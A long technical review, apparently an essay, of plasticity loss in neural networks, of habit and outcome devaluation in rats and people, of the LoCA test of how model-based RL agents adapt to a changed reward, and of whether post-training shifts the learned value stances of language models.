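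They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, PPO learned well until the first change and did worse and worse afterwards. When they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. A reinforcement learning agent can therefore lose plasticity even when its environment stays the same, probably because its own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

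Abbas and colleagues tested Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on a repeating series of Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and then moved on to the next, keeping its weights and replay buffer. On most games it did well on the first visit and much worse on later ones, sometimes to the point of not improving at all. They used Rainbow's first-visit results to estimate how an agent that started afresh on every visit would do, and Rainbow eventually did worse than this estimate. Because some experiments took 50 days, they ran each one only a few times, and they say their results show that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

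The agent also showed no sign of remembering games it had played before, so its trouble learning did not come from retaining what it had learned earlier. Using a different kind of unit removed most of the plasticity loss, and the agent could then learn each game about as well on later visits as on the first. Catastrophic forgetting remained, so it still had to start over each time.

Changing the rules within one game did less damage. Across ten modes of Breakout, Rainbow lost plasticity, most clearly in modes that gave the player new ways to control the ball. In Freeway it relearned faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it held up in all but one mode. A door that stops giving reward is a much smaller change than a new game. The strongest demonstrations of plasticity loss use long series of large changes, so they may overstate how hard it is to revalue a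 single means to a goal. But Lyle and colleagues say that plasticity loss occurs most reliably when the same inputs come to require different outputs and the network has to overwrite its old predictions, as it would when revaluing the key.

### Units that stop responding

Many of these networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, then outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient for an incoming weight, which determines how training changes it, is the product of the input on that connection, the slope of the unit's output at z, and an error signal from later layers. If z is negative, the slope is 0, so the gradient is 0 however large the error signal is. If z is negative for every input in the data, the unit's incoming weights stop changing, and researchers call the unit dead. It can recover only if earlier layers change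 enough to make z positive again.

Up to 25% of units were dead after the 800 scrambled-digit tasks. In Rainbow, fewer than 1% of the units in the layers that compute values remained active. Rainbow's weights changed only 20% as much on its tenth visit to the game Alien as on its first, even though its error was large. The weights of an agent that had played only Alien changed 75% as much.

A sudden change in the task can make the Adam optimizer take steps large enough to kill units. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. At its usual settings, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each update and the second keeps 99.9%. If the gradient jumps from almost nothing to a large constant size, the first average catches up much sooner, and the steps grow to about 6.5 times their normal size within a dozen updates. Lyle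 and colleagues found that this killed most of a network's units when they gave it new random labels to memorize. Adjusting Adam's settings prevented it.

A unit can also become less useful without dying. If z is positive for every input, a ReLU passes z on unchanged, and a network with many such units behaves more like a linear one. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that the number of these units also jumps immediately after the task changes.

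### Growing weights and shrinking steps

Network weights tend to grow during training. In many modern networks, this slows learning because of normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network to a standard size. If f is the output of a normalized layer with weights w, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c makes no difference:

f(cw) = f(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇f(cw) = ∇f(w), so the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. The same holds for the error L, which depends on these weights only through f. Now write w as αu, where α is the length of the weight vector and u has length 1. The layer's output depends only on u. An ordinary gradient step with step size η is

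αu′ = αu − η∇L(αu) = αu − (η/α)∇L(u)

Dividing by α gives

u′ = u − (η/α²)∇L(u)

The effective learning rate, which is how much an update changes what the layer computes, is η/‖w‖². If the weights double in length, each update has a quarter of that effect. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derived this result and showed that Adam only partly avoids the problem. Adam's steps do not depend on the size of the gradient, so its effective rate is η/‖w‖.

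Training itself makes the weights grow. Scaling w leaves the error unchanged, so the gradient is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step gives ‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖², which is larger than ‖w‖² unless the gradient is 0. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, can balance this growth. Van Laarhoven estimates that under plain gradient descent with decay strength λ, the length of w settles at around (η/λ)^(1/4). The effective rate then settles near √(ηλ) instead of falling to 0.

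In the key-and-door example, cutting the step size tenfold delayed the switch to the coin from 23 visits to 229. If the weights of a normalized layer grew to about 3.2 times their old length, the layer's effective step size would also fall tenfold, even though the programmer's setting hadn't changed. The critic would still move in the right direction, but more slowly.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, showed that this can cause plasticity loss. They trained a network to memorize random labels for the CIFAR-10 images and replaced the labels 500 times. With normalization, the weights grew, the network's outputs became less sensitive to changes in the weights, and it did worse on later tasks. When they scaled the weights back to their original length after each task, the network kept learning as well as a fresh one.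 Because this rescaling doesn't change what the network computes, the loss came from the size of its learning steps rather than from what it had already learned.

They also found that the slowdown is often useful. On a single task, some parts of an agent's value function need a small effective learning rate, and the agent can learn them badly if its rate never falls far enough. The decay that helps a critic settle on accurate values can therefore also make it slow to change them when the reward changes.

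### Fewer distinct features

A layer with many units may still produce little variety if most of its units carry the same information. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. They recorded a layer's outputs on 2,000 images as a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total, the effective rank is

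exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. In the scrambled-digit experiment, effective rank fell as the network lost plasticity. The network may have found a solution with few features for each task and then had to start the next task from that solution.

But a network can have many distinct features and still be unable to learn a new task. Wang and colleagues prove this with a small ReLU network that gets n different inputs. Its features have rank n − 2, almost the maximum, but they respond identically to two of the inputs, and the new task is to give those two inputs different outputs. The gradient for every weight is exactly 0, so training never reduces the error, while a wide enough network with random features can remove almost all of it in one step. They designed this case to prove the point and do not present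 it as typical.

This matters for revaluation because the agent may need a distinction that its features do not make. If only red doors lose their reward and the critic's features ignore colour, a high effective rank won't help. The critic could lower the value of all keys together, but it would have to learn to distinguish colours before it could lower the value of only the keys to red doors.

### Sharp curvature and large targets

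Gradient descent can also fail because the error curves too sharply. Suppose the error along one direction is (λ/2)x², where λ is the curvature. One step of size η takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step moves x further from the minimum. A step size that worked early in training can therefore become too large if the curvature increases.

Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that networks often lose plasticity without any dead units, and their experiments suggest that curvature is a crucial factor. Ordinary training produced sharper curvature than random weight changes of the same size, both on the task the network was learning and on new tasks.

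In PPO, the actor's randomness can affect curvature. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that draw each action from a bell curve of width σ, which usually narrows during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature in proportion to 1/σ². Narrowing the curve to a tenth of its width would then multiply the curvature by a hundred. So an agent whose actions are nearly deterministic tries fewer alternatives and learns less stably from those it does try.

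The size of the numbers a critic has to predict also matters. In TD learning, the targets usually grow as the agent gets better at earning reward. In their 2024 study of separate causes, Lyle and colleagues isolated this effect by training networks to predict random numbers for MNIST images, with a constant added to every number, and then giving them new random numbers to learn. Networks trained with larger constants did worse on the new numbers, even though the first task never changed during training. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to the network representing the constant along one direction in its features, which becomes much larger than all the others. A critic whose values are all near 1,000 might similarly have trouble learning that one of them should be 9 lower.

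They concluded that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, since another can still operate when one is prevented. Grieco and colleagues say that there is still no consensus on the causes and that most proposed explanations have known counterexamples.

### Traps for gradient descent

Most of these accounts describe what goes wrong but don't explain why further training doesn't fix it. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta et al., 2025) gives a mathematical explanation. It defines a trap as a set of weight settings where the gradient always points along the set and never out of it. Once training enters such a set, gradient descent stays there, and this can be true whatever the new data are.

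Dead units create one kind of trap because weights with zero gradient don't change. Duplicate units create another. If two units in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they give the same output for every input and receive the same error signal. A connection's gradient is the output of the unit it comes from times the error signal of the unit it feeds, so matching connections on the two units get the same gradient and change by the same amount. The units therefore stay identical, even under Adam if its running averages for them start out equal. Joudaki and colleagues prove that groups of units can be trapped under a looser condition, in which only certain sums of their weights have to match.

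They tested the theory by training a network, widening it by copying its units, and training it further. Under plain gradient descent, the copies stayed identical. Adding noise 1% the size of the gradient for a single step was enough for a simple network to start escaping the trap, though an image transformer stayed close to it. They also trained four types of network on a series of 40 image tasks and found that dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell.

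Joudaki and colleagues argue that learning well leads networks toward these traps. As a network masters a task, it tends to compress its features into a few directions, which helps it generalize but leaves many units redundant. This happens when training reorganizes features, so it is a different obstacle from the lazy learning that Nguyen and colleagues found in language models, where features hardly change.

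The traps limit what a network can learn, but its outputs can still change. If every unit has an exact copy, the network can still compute anything that a network half as wide could, and that smaller network can learn that a door is empty. Only a much more complete collapse, such as Rainbow's, would stop a value from changing at all.

### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models on real text in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They used eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens (words or parts of words). They trained the models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the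 cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error on unseen Vietnamese text fell.

At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5% over its result after the first cycle, and the 53-million-parameter model by 0.5%. Every model eventually got worse, the two smallest right after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh.

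They defined the onset as the point where learning of Vietnamese was at its best, and fitted a formula to it:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of language blocks a model has trained on and P is its number of parameters. Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times as many parameters lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The formula gives these predictions:

| Parameters | Language blocks before onset | Tokens before onset | Tokens per parameter |
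|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.5 | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 83 million | 46 | 230 billion | 2,800 |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

The last two rows are extrapolations beyond the models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and the line fits the 12- and 53-million-parameter models poorly. Still, the researchers cite some outside support. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but found no consistent sign of this in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained for as long.

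The onset also combines two effects. Vietnamese becomes easier to learn as the model learns more about language in general, and harder to learn as plasticity declines. The model learns Vietnamese best at the point where the second effect overtakes the first, so plasticity may start to decline before then.

The three smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese even without switching between languages, when they were trained on a constant mixture of all eight, though the decline was slower. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn.

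None of the usual symptoms explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight size fell between the 8th and 20th cycles, while its learning of Vietnamese was getting worse. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while performance kept declining.

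For the larger models, these are small changes in how efficiently a model learns a whole language, much milder than the collapse of the Atari agent. They give little reason to expect that a large model would be unable to learn a single new fact about a reward. But they suggest that long training can impair later learning even when the data doesn't change.

### Sudden and gradual change

Rewards may disappear overnight or decline over years, and the speed of the change affects how much it harms a network. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random labels for CIFAR-10 and replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, making smaller changes more often so that the total was the same. Replacing 1% at a time did very little harm, but replacing 10% caused a rapid decline, and larger changes were worse.

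In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) created gradual changes by blending one task into the next. For random image labels, they gradually moved each label from the old class to an even spread over all classes, then to the new class. For tasks without matching examples, they trained on a mixture of the two tasks and slowly raised the new task's share. They tested trainability and generalizability on images and short synthetic texts.

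When the labels changed suddenly between tasks, an ordinary network memorizing random MNIST labels fell from 100% accuracy to chance within 50 tasks. In a comparison of different speeds of change, accuracy dropped after 20 tasks when the labels changed all at once. Changing them in two steps helped somewhat, and with 50 steps accuracy stayed close to perfect throughout. A small language model learning a series of ciphers showed the same pattern, but sudden changes hurt it after only 12 tasks.

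They explain this with the shape of the error function. A well-trained network sits at the bottom of a basin. If the task changes slightly, the basin moves slightly, and gradient descent can follow it to the new bottom. After a sudden change, the network may land somewhere unrelated and get stuck in a poor solution. They prove that gradient descent can follow any number of small changes, provided each one only stretches or rotates the error function a little. But such a change leaves the lowest possible error the same, so the proof assumes that a good solution always remains nearby.

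Gradual change does not always protect a network from losing plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found plasticity loss on a prediction problem that they designed to change slowly. The ant on constant friction and the language models on a constant mixture got worse even though their tasks never changed.

A replay buffer makes a sudden change more gradual because its mixture of old and new door openings shifts slowly, which is almost the same as Liu and Mou's mixing of tasks. The buffer delays the correction of the key's value, but it may also make the correction easier for the network to learn. This benefit lasts only while the buffer still holds old data. Rainbow also kept its buffer when the game changed, but the usual buffer for Atari agents holds only a million frames, so the old game's frames would have been gone after the first twentieth of each 20-million-frame visit.

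## What happens when a reward changes after training

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how animals respond when one reward loses its value and everything else stays the same. In 2020, computer scientists adapted their method to artificial agents.

### Rats, levers and habits

The lever experiments described earlier use a method called outcome devaluation. In 1982, the psychologist C. D. Adams reported that overtrained rats keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want, while moderately trained rats press less.

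Pressing the lever releases a pellet into a tray, and the rat then has to go to the tray to eat. Daw and colleagues point out that training affects these two actions differently. Even after extensive training, rats visit the tray less once they dislike the food. The evidence for this is weaker, since in one experiment the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats. But it suggests that habits form more easily for actions further from the reward.

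Overtraining does not seem to destroy a rat's ability to revalue. When experimenters cut off the dopamine supply to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, rats learned to press a lever normally but stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. Disabling the infralimbic cortex, another brain region, restored that sensitivity in rats with an established habit. So an overtrained rat can apparently still work out that pressing is pointless, but a different system controls its behavior.

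Daw and colleagues explain the switch by supposing that the brain has two systems, one that searches ahead and one that caches values, and follows whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, search is more certain because each new observation immediately affects its estimates for every action, while the cache has to pass information back step by step. With more training, the errors that build up during search matter more. In their simulations, the cache eventually became more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food. Search remained more certain for the tray, which is one step away, and when the simulated rat had two actions and two foods, which spread its experience more thinly. On this account, habits rest on a reasonable assumption that the world has not changed.

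### Overtraining in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of practice in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for snacks on one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group was less likely to stop pressing for that snack.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce such an effect, including two close replications of the snack experiment. All five failed.

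| What participants did | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48, or 96 over two days |
| Pressed keys to win pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 over three days |
| Pressed keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 2 sessions | 12 over three days |
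| Pressed keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 session | 6 over three days |

People generally adapted well. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told participants so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected. Extra practice did not reliably shrink the difference. In the noise experiment, the effect of training came close to significance, but the people with the most practice adapted about as well as those with the least. In the New York snack experiment, the three-day group had pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times. The data were about four times more likely if practice made no difference to adaptation than if it did.

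Telling people that an electrode is off may prompt them to think about what they are doing. This is less of a concern in the snack experiments, where people ate until they were full.

In 2022, Pool, Gera and colleagues ran a larger version of the snack experiment, with more than 300 people in four laboratories, and registered their analysis in advance (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*). Longer training had no significant effect at any site. When they combined their results with the earlier snack experiments, devaluation had a slightly larger effect after moderate training (0.54 standard deviations) than after extensive training (0.41), but the difference could easily be due to chance. An unplanned analysis suggested that people with little stress became habitual with practice, while highly stressed people were habitual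 from the start. This might explain the conflicting results, but it needs a separate test.

Overtraining makes rats slower to change their behavior after a reward loses value, but researchers have not reliably shown the same effect in people. The human tests, like the rat tests, withhold the reward, so they cannot show how quickly a person would learn that the action is no longer worthwhile.

### The LoCA test

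van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a comparable test for machines, which they named Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. It can use almost any environment with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. A zone around T1 works as a one-way passage, so an agent that enters it cannot leave except by finishing the episode.

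| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

Only one reward changes, but in a small environment the best action changes in almost every state. Suppose the discount is 0.97, as in the grid world, and the agent stands 12 steps from both end points. Heading for T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹² ≈ 2.78 before the change and 0.69 after it, while heading for T2 is worth 1.39 throughout. More generally, the agent should head for T1 before the change and T2 after it, unless the other end point is at least 23 steps closer.

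In phase 2 the agent can see the new reward any number of times, but it never sees the route that leads there. In the earlier example, this would be like repeatedly placing the agent directly in front of the empty door. The key's stored value would stay at 9, and only an agent with a model of its environment could infer from the empty door that the key is now worth less.

van Seijen and colleagues measured the result during phase 3. They paused training at intervals, started the agent about halfway between the end points, and recorded the fraction f of test episodes in which it reached T2 in time. With Δ training steps between tests, the LoCA regret is

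Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

An agent that goes to T2 from the first test has a regret of 0. In the grid world, a tabular agent that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of 0, even with a step size ten times smaller. Sarsa, which stores values and has no model, had a regret of about 14,900 steps, which rose to about 134,800 with the smaller step size. The test therefore doesn't penalize slow learning in an agent that plans well, because the agent has time to catch up in phase 2.

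### Three planners that learn equally well

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the scoring in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They argued that phase 3 gives the agent fresh data from everywhere, so relearning there is weak evidence of planning. An agent passes their version if its return is close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2, with test episodes that can start anywhere.

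In one experiment, three tabular agents each learned a model of a grid world and used it to update one stored value at each step. All three learned the first task about equally well, but only one passed the test after the reward changed.

| What the model predicts | Which state's value the agent updates | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A state chosen at random | Yes |
| One step ahead | The state the agent is in | No |
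| Two steps ahead | A state chosen at random | No |

The agent that updated only its current state never left the zone during phase 2, so it never revised its values outside the zone. Its model contained the new reward, but the agent did not use the model to recompute the values that depended on that reward.

The two-step model failed because its predictions depended on the old policy. It predicted where the agent would be after two steps, given the current state and the first action. The second action came from the agent's usual behaviour, which by the end of phase 1 was to head for T1. Phase 2 brought no data to replace these predictions for states outside the zone. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same problem in 2020. Models that looked two or five steps ahead learned a single task with less regret than a one-step model, but their LoCA regrets were about 24,900 and 34,800, compared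 with 1,700 for the one-step model.

Both failed planners did worse in phase 2 than Sarsa, which kept walking to T1 and collecting its reward of 1. The planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The agent that updated only its current state was probably drawn to the edge of the zone because states just outside it kept their high values, but had no reason to enter because the values inside had dropped.

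These agents used tables, which have no units that can die and no weights that can grow too large for their step size, so loss of plasticity cannot explain why they failed.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Deep agents that plan can fail in the same ways. MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns a one-step model, uses it to search a few steps ahead, then relies on a stored value for the situation at the end of the search. On a task where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, van Seijen and colleagues measured a LoCA regret of about 2,200 for MuZero's best setting and 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero did better than Sarsa, but a good planner can reach a regret of 0 even with a small step size.

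Wan and colleagues trace part of the problem to how MuZero trains its value network. When MuZero visits a state, it computes an improved value by search and saves it in a replay buffer. Later training moves the network's predictions toward the saved values. In phase 2, the saved values for states outside the zone all date from when T1 gave a reward of 4, so more training on them only reinforces the old values, even in a perfectly plastic network.

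The next tests used PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model from camera images. PlaNet searches for good sequences of actions in its model, and DreamerV2 trains an actor and a critic on imagined experience from its model. The task was to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets and hold it there, with a reward at every step on target. Both agents learned the first phase but failed to adapt in the second.

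If an agent's replay buffer kept everything, it held old visits to T1 with a reward of 4 alongside new ones with a reward of 1. In a later, similar experiment, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, which is the average if half of the stored visits were old. T2 gives a reward of only 2, so an agent with this estimate would still prefer T1. The average would drop below 2 only once old visits made up less than a third of the total.

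Emptying the buffer when the reward changed let DreamerV2 predict the right reward at T1, but left it no data from outside the zone to train on. Its predictions there became completely wrong, an example of catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting is therefore not a dependable way to remove an outdated value, because the agent must still remember what T2 is worth to know that it is now better than T1.

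Wan and colleagues also found that the dilemma is avoidable when states share little of the network. They modified Dyna, which learns a model and updates its values with transitions the model predicts. Their version was linear, and each state activated only a few features, so learning about T1 barely affected predictions elsewhere. It came close to the best possible return in phase 2, even when half of the car's moves were random, but it needed a large buffer of visited states to plan from. With a small buffer, states inside the zone soon crowded out the rest, and planning no longer reached the states whose values had to change. When they replaced the linear model with neural networks, no buffer size they tried was enough.

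### Forgetting only what is nearby

Deleting old data is harmful only if the data are still accurate. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that deletes old samples only when new ones arrive from nearby states. If the buffer already holds a set number of samples from near the new one, it removes the oldest of them.

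The agent first has to learn which states are near each other. It explores at random, and a network f learns to turn each state into a short list of numbers. For a state s, a state s′ one action away and a random set of other states s̄, training minimizes

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

The first term pulls neighbouring states together. The second pushes the others away until their squared distances add up to about β, a positive number that the programmer chooses. The network f then stays fixed, and two states count as neighbours if their lists are closer than a set distance.

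In the key-and-door example, an ordinary buffer of a million steps kept the key's value above 3 for about 667,000 steps. If the new buffer kept at most 100 samples from around the door, the last record of the old reward would disappear after 100 visits to the empty door, and the agent would still have its records of the coin.

With this buffer, a neural version of Dyna adapted in phase 2 on the car task and in a small grid world with image inputs. On the car task the buffer held about 30,000 samples, while the agent failed to adapt even with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted. They train on sequences, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the old sequences and blanked out only the outdated rewards, which let the agents keep learning how the arm moves. DreamerV2's estimate for T1 settled near the correct value of 1.

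The two largest ordinary buffers in the grid world, with 900,000 and 1.8 million samples, also let the agent come close to the best return early in phase 2, but its performance then fell. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues explain that, for a time, the new rewards at T1 already outnumber the old ones while data from elsewhere are still plentiful. They attribute the later decline to the buffer deleting the phase 1 samples. That cannot be quite right for the largest buffer, which had room for every sample of the experiment. Its phase 1 samples shrank to a sixth of the data, and this dilution seems to have been enough to cause the decline. In both cases the network learned the new value of the route to T1 and then lost it.

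The fix relies on random exploration to learn which states are close, which would not work where the interesting states are hard to reach. The list of neighbours is fixed, so a change in how the environment works, such as a new wall, could make it wrong. The goals in the arm task are only about 25 actions away on average, and agents with more distant goals might also need better planning.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made agents adapt faster by dividing up the model as well as the data. Their agent groups states with similar rewards and gives each group its own part of the network for predicting rewards. When it receives a reward that doesn't fit what it has seen, it finds the group affected, discards that group's old samples and retrains only its part of the network. Neural Dyna, PlaNet and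 Dreamer all adapted faster this way than with the local-forgetting buffer, including when the rewards were noisy and when the zone around T1 became slippery after the change.

In every run the agent found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. This grouping suits a test in which exactly one of three rewards changes. In an environment with many similar rewards, the groups might not match what has changed as closely.

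### Whether the agents could still learn

The successes with new buffers are the best evidence that the deep agents had not failed for lack of plasticity. When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which data DreamerV2 trained on, the same kind of network, after the same first phase, learned the new reward and changed its behaviour. DreamerV2 with an emptied buffer also learned the new reward at T1 correctly, so its network could still overwrite an old estimate.

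One result fits this explanation less well. Wan and colleagues used phase 3, where training episodes can start anywhere again, to check whether an agent could learn the second task at all. DreamerV2 could when its buffer was emptied at the start of each phase, but with the full buffer, no setting reached 80% of the best possible return. Even after much longer training, the best of these full-buffer agents still went to T1, though T2 now gave twice the reward and nothing blocked the way to it.

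This comes closer to an entrenched value than anything else in the LoCA experiments. Wan and colleagues blame the stale data, and DreamerV2's estimate for T1 was still too high at the end of phase 3. But each time the agent went to T1, it added a new sample with a reward of 1, and much longer training should have diluted the old ones. Emptying the buffer had a second advantage, because Wan and colleagues refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. These may have shown the agent the way to T2, while the agent with the full buffer kept returning to the target it already preferred. Training a fresh network on the full buffer, as in the test by Nikishin and colleagues, would have helped to separate a fault in the data from a fault in the network, but Wan and colleagues did not run that comparison.

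The agents had also trained only briefly by the standards of plasticity research. Phase 1 lasted between 100,000 and 2 million steps, with a constant reward, while the simulated ant that Dohare and colleagues trained on constant friction improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed. Adams varied how long his rats practised but gave them no chance to learn that pressing now led to bad food. The LoCA agents could learn about the new reward, but each experiment used only one length of training before the change. An experiment on entrenchment would have to vary the length of training, let the agents learn about the new reward, and count how many visits to the empty door an agent needs before it stops taking the key.

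## Can later training change the values a language model learned first?

Studies of language models come closer to the experiment the LoCA researchers did not run. Researchers train a model to give one kind of answer, then train it further on data that favor another, and vary the training at both stages.

After pretraining, developers usually put a language model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference optimization, which uses comparisons or rewards to make preferred responses more likely. PPO does this with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without a reward model. Some of the studies also use GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

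In these studies, a model's "values" are its stances on contested questions or its answers to opinion surveys. None of them shows that a model holds a stance as a means to something else. A model that favors immigration might treat it as good in itself or as good for the economy, or might only have learned which words tend to follow the question. So the studies can show whether a learned preference survives contrary training, but not whether a model keeps valuing a means after it stops valuing the end.

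### Stances that form early in fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed two Llama-3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen-3 models (4 and 8 billion) through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. They chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. At regular intervals, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

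The averages give three probabilities for each topic. The drift magnitude is the change in one of these probabilities over a stage of training. The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its peak or low.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the models' stances quickly, even on datasets meant to teach them to follow instructions rather than hold opinions. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When the same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and responses, its probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and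 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Preference optimization on two standard datasets changed values much less, but the effect was not always tiny. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the standard datasets barely changed the models' values because the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. They generated a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. DPO toward the opposing responses raised the WildChat-trained Llama-3-3B's probability of opposing immigration by 0.46 and of opposing abortion by 0.90. So the similarity of stances in ordinary preference data explains much of why the models' earlier values persisted.

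The abortion result is less of a reversal than it looks, since at least 85% of that model's answers had been neutral. Models that trained on Alpaca are a better test because they leaned toward support. In these, PPO with the same data cut support for immigration by 0.35 and raised opposition by 0.37. (The reported magnitudes are identical for the Llama and Qwen versions of this experiment, so at least one set must be a mistake.)

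PPO and SimPO raised the WildChat-trained model's probability of opposing immigration by only 0.08 and 0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for diverging from the SFT model. SimPO's training signal weakens once the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. Both methods also used a learning rate one twentieth of DPO's, which may partly explain why they changed the model so little.

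### Training a preference away

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly whether learned values can be removed. They took survey questions that most US Republicans and most US Democrats answer differently, and reworded 100 of them in 25 ways each to make training data. Their agreement score is the number of questions to which a model gives the Democratic answer, divided by the number to which it gives either party's answer. A score of 0.5 means the model favors neither party.

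Eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B were first trained by SFT, each on a different mixture of examples, with between 0% and 100% giving the Democratic answer. The copies' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Each copy was then trained further on the same eleven mixtures, with different methods. The table shows what happened to the copy that had seen only Republican answers. "Roughly balanced" means a score between 0.4 and 0.6.

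| Second stage | Mixtures that left it leaning Republican | Mixtures that left it roughly balanced | Mixtures that left it leaning Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0–40% Democratic | 50% | 60–100% |
| DPO | 0–60% Democratic | 70% | 80–100% |
| GRPO | All | None | None |

A second round of SFT could restore balance from all eleven starting points, always with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. The same was true of Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, so these models could still change their answers.

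DPO kept more of the original preference, and its formula shows why. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the model's odds of giving A over B are o₀ when DPO begins. If a fraction p of the training pairs favor A, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds are

o₀ × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how far the model moves. With balanced data, p is 0.5, the second factor is 1 and the odds stay at o₀. DPO trains the model to change its odds relative to where it started, while SFT trains it to match the proportions in the data. So a perfectly plastic network would keep its old preference under DPO with balanced data, as Liu and colleagues found that their models roughly did.

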